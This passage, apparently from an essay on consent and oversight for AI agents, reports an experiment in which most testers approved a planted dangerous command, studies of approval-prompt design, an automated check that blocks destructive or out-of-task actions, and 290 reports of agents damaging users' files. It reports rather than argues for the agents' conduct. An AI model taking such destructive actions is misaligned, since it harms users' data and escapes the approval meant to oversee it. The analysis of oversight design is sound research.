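In an experiment, Anthropic replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also benefits if people let its agent work for longer.

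More informative prompts help people refuse unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, but only 29 of 120 when they saw the most informative one. Approval of legitimate requests fell only from 92 to 86 per cent. So a yes to an uninformative prompt is poor evidence that the user would accept the consequences.

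In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The check approves actions that seem safe and blocks ones that seem destructive or outside the task. Users who had chosen another setting keep it, and the others receive a notice and can switch back. This resembles opt-out donation, and on Saunders's view a user who has seen the notice and carries on may well have consented. Unlike a potential donor, she can also find out what happened and change the setting the next day.

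Records of agents' actions can show how often users reverse an action or complain about it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents that damaged people's files, and in 80 of them the user had turned off approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These reports identify real mistakes but can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counted the times when nothing went wrong or when the user didn't notice. If Priya says nothing about a hotel booking, she might like the hotel, or she might not have opened the confirmation.

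A developer could ask a random sample of silent users whether they noticed what the agent did and whether they would have allowed it. A government could do the same with living people who have not registered a decision. But if Priya says a week later that she would have allowed the booking, she is too late to permit it. Nora would also be too late if she heard about the book only that evening.
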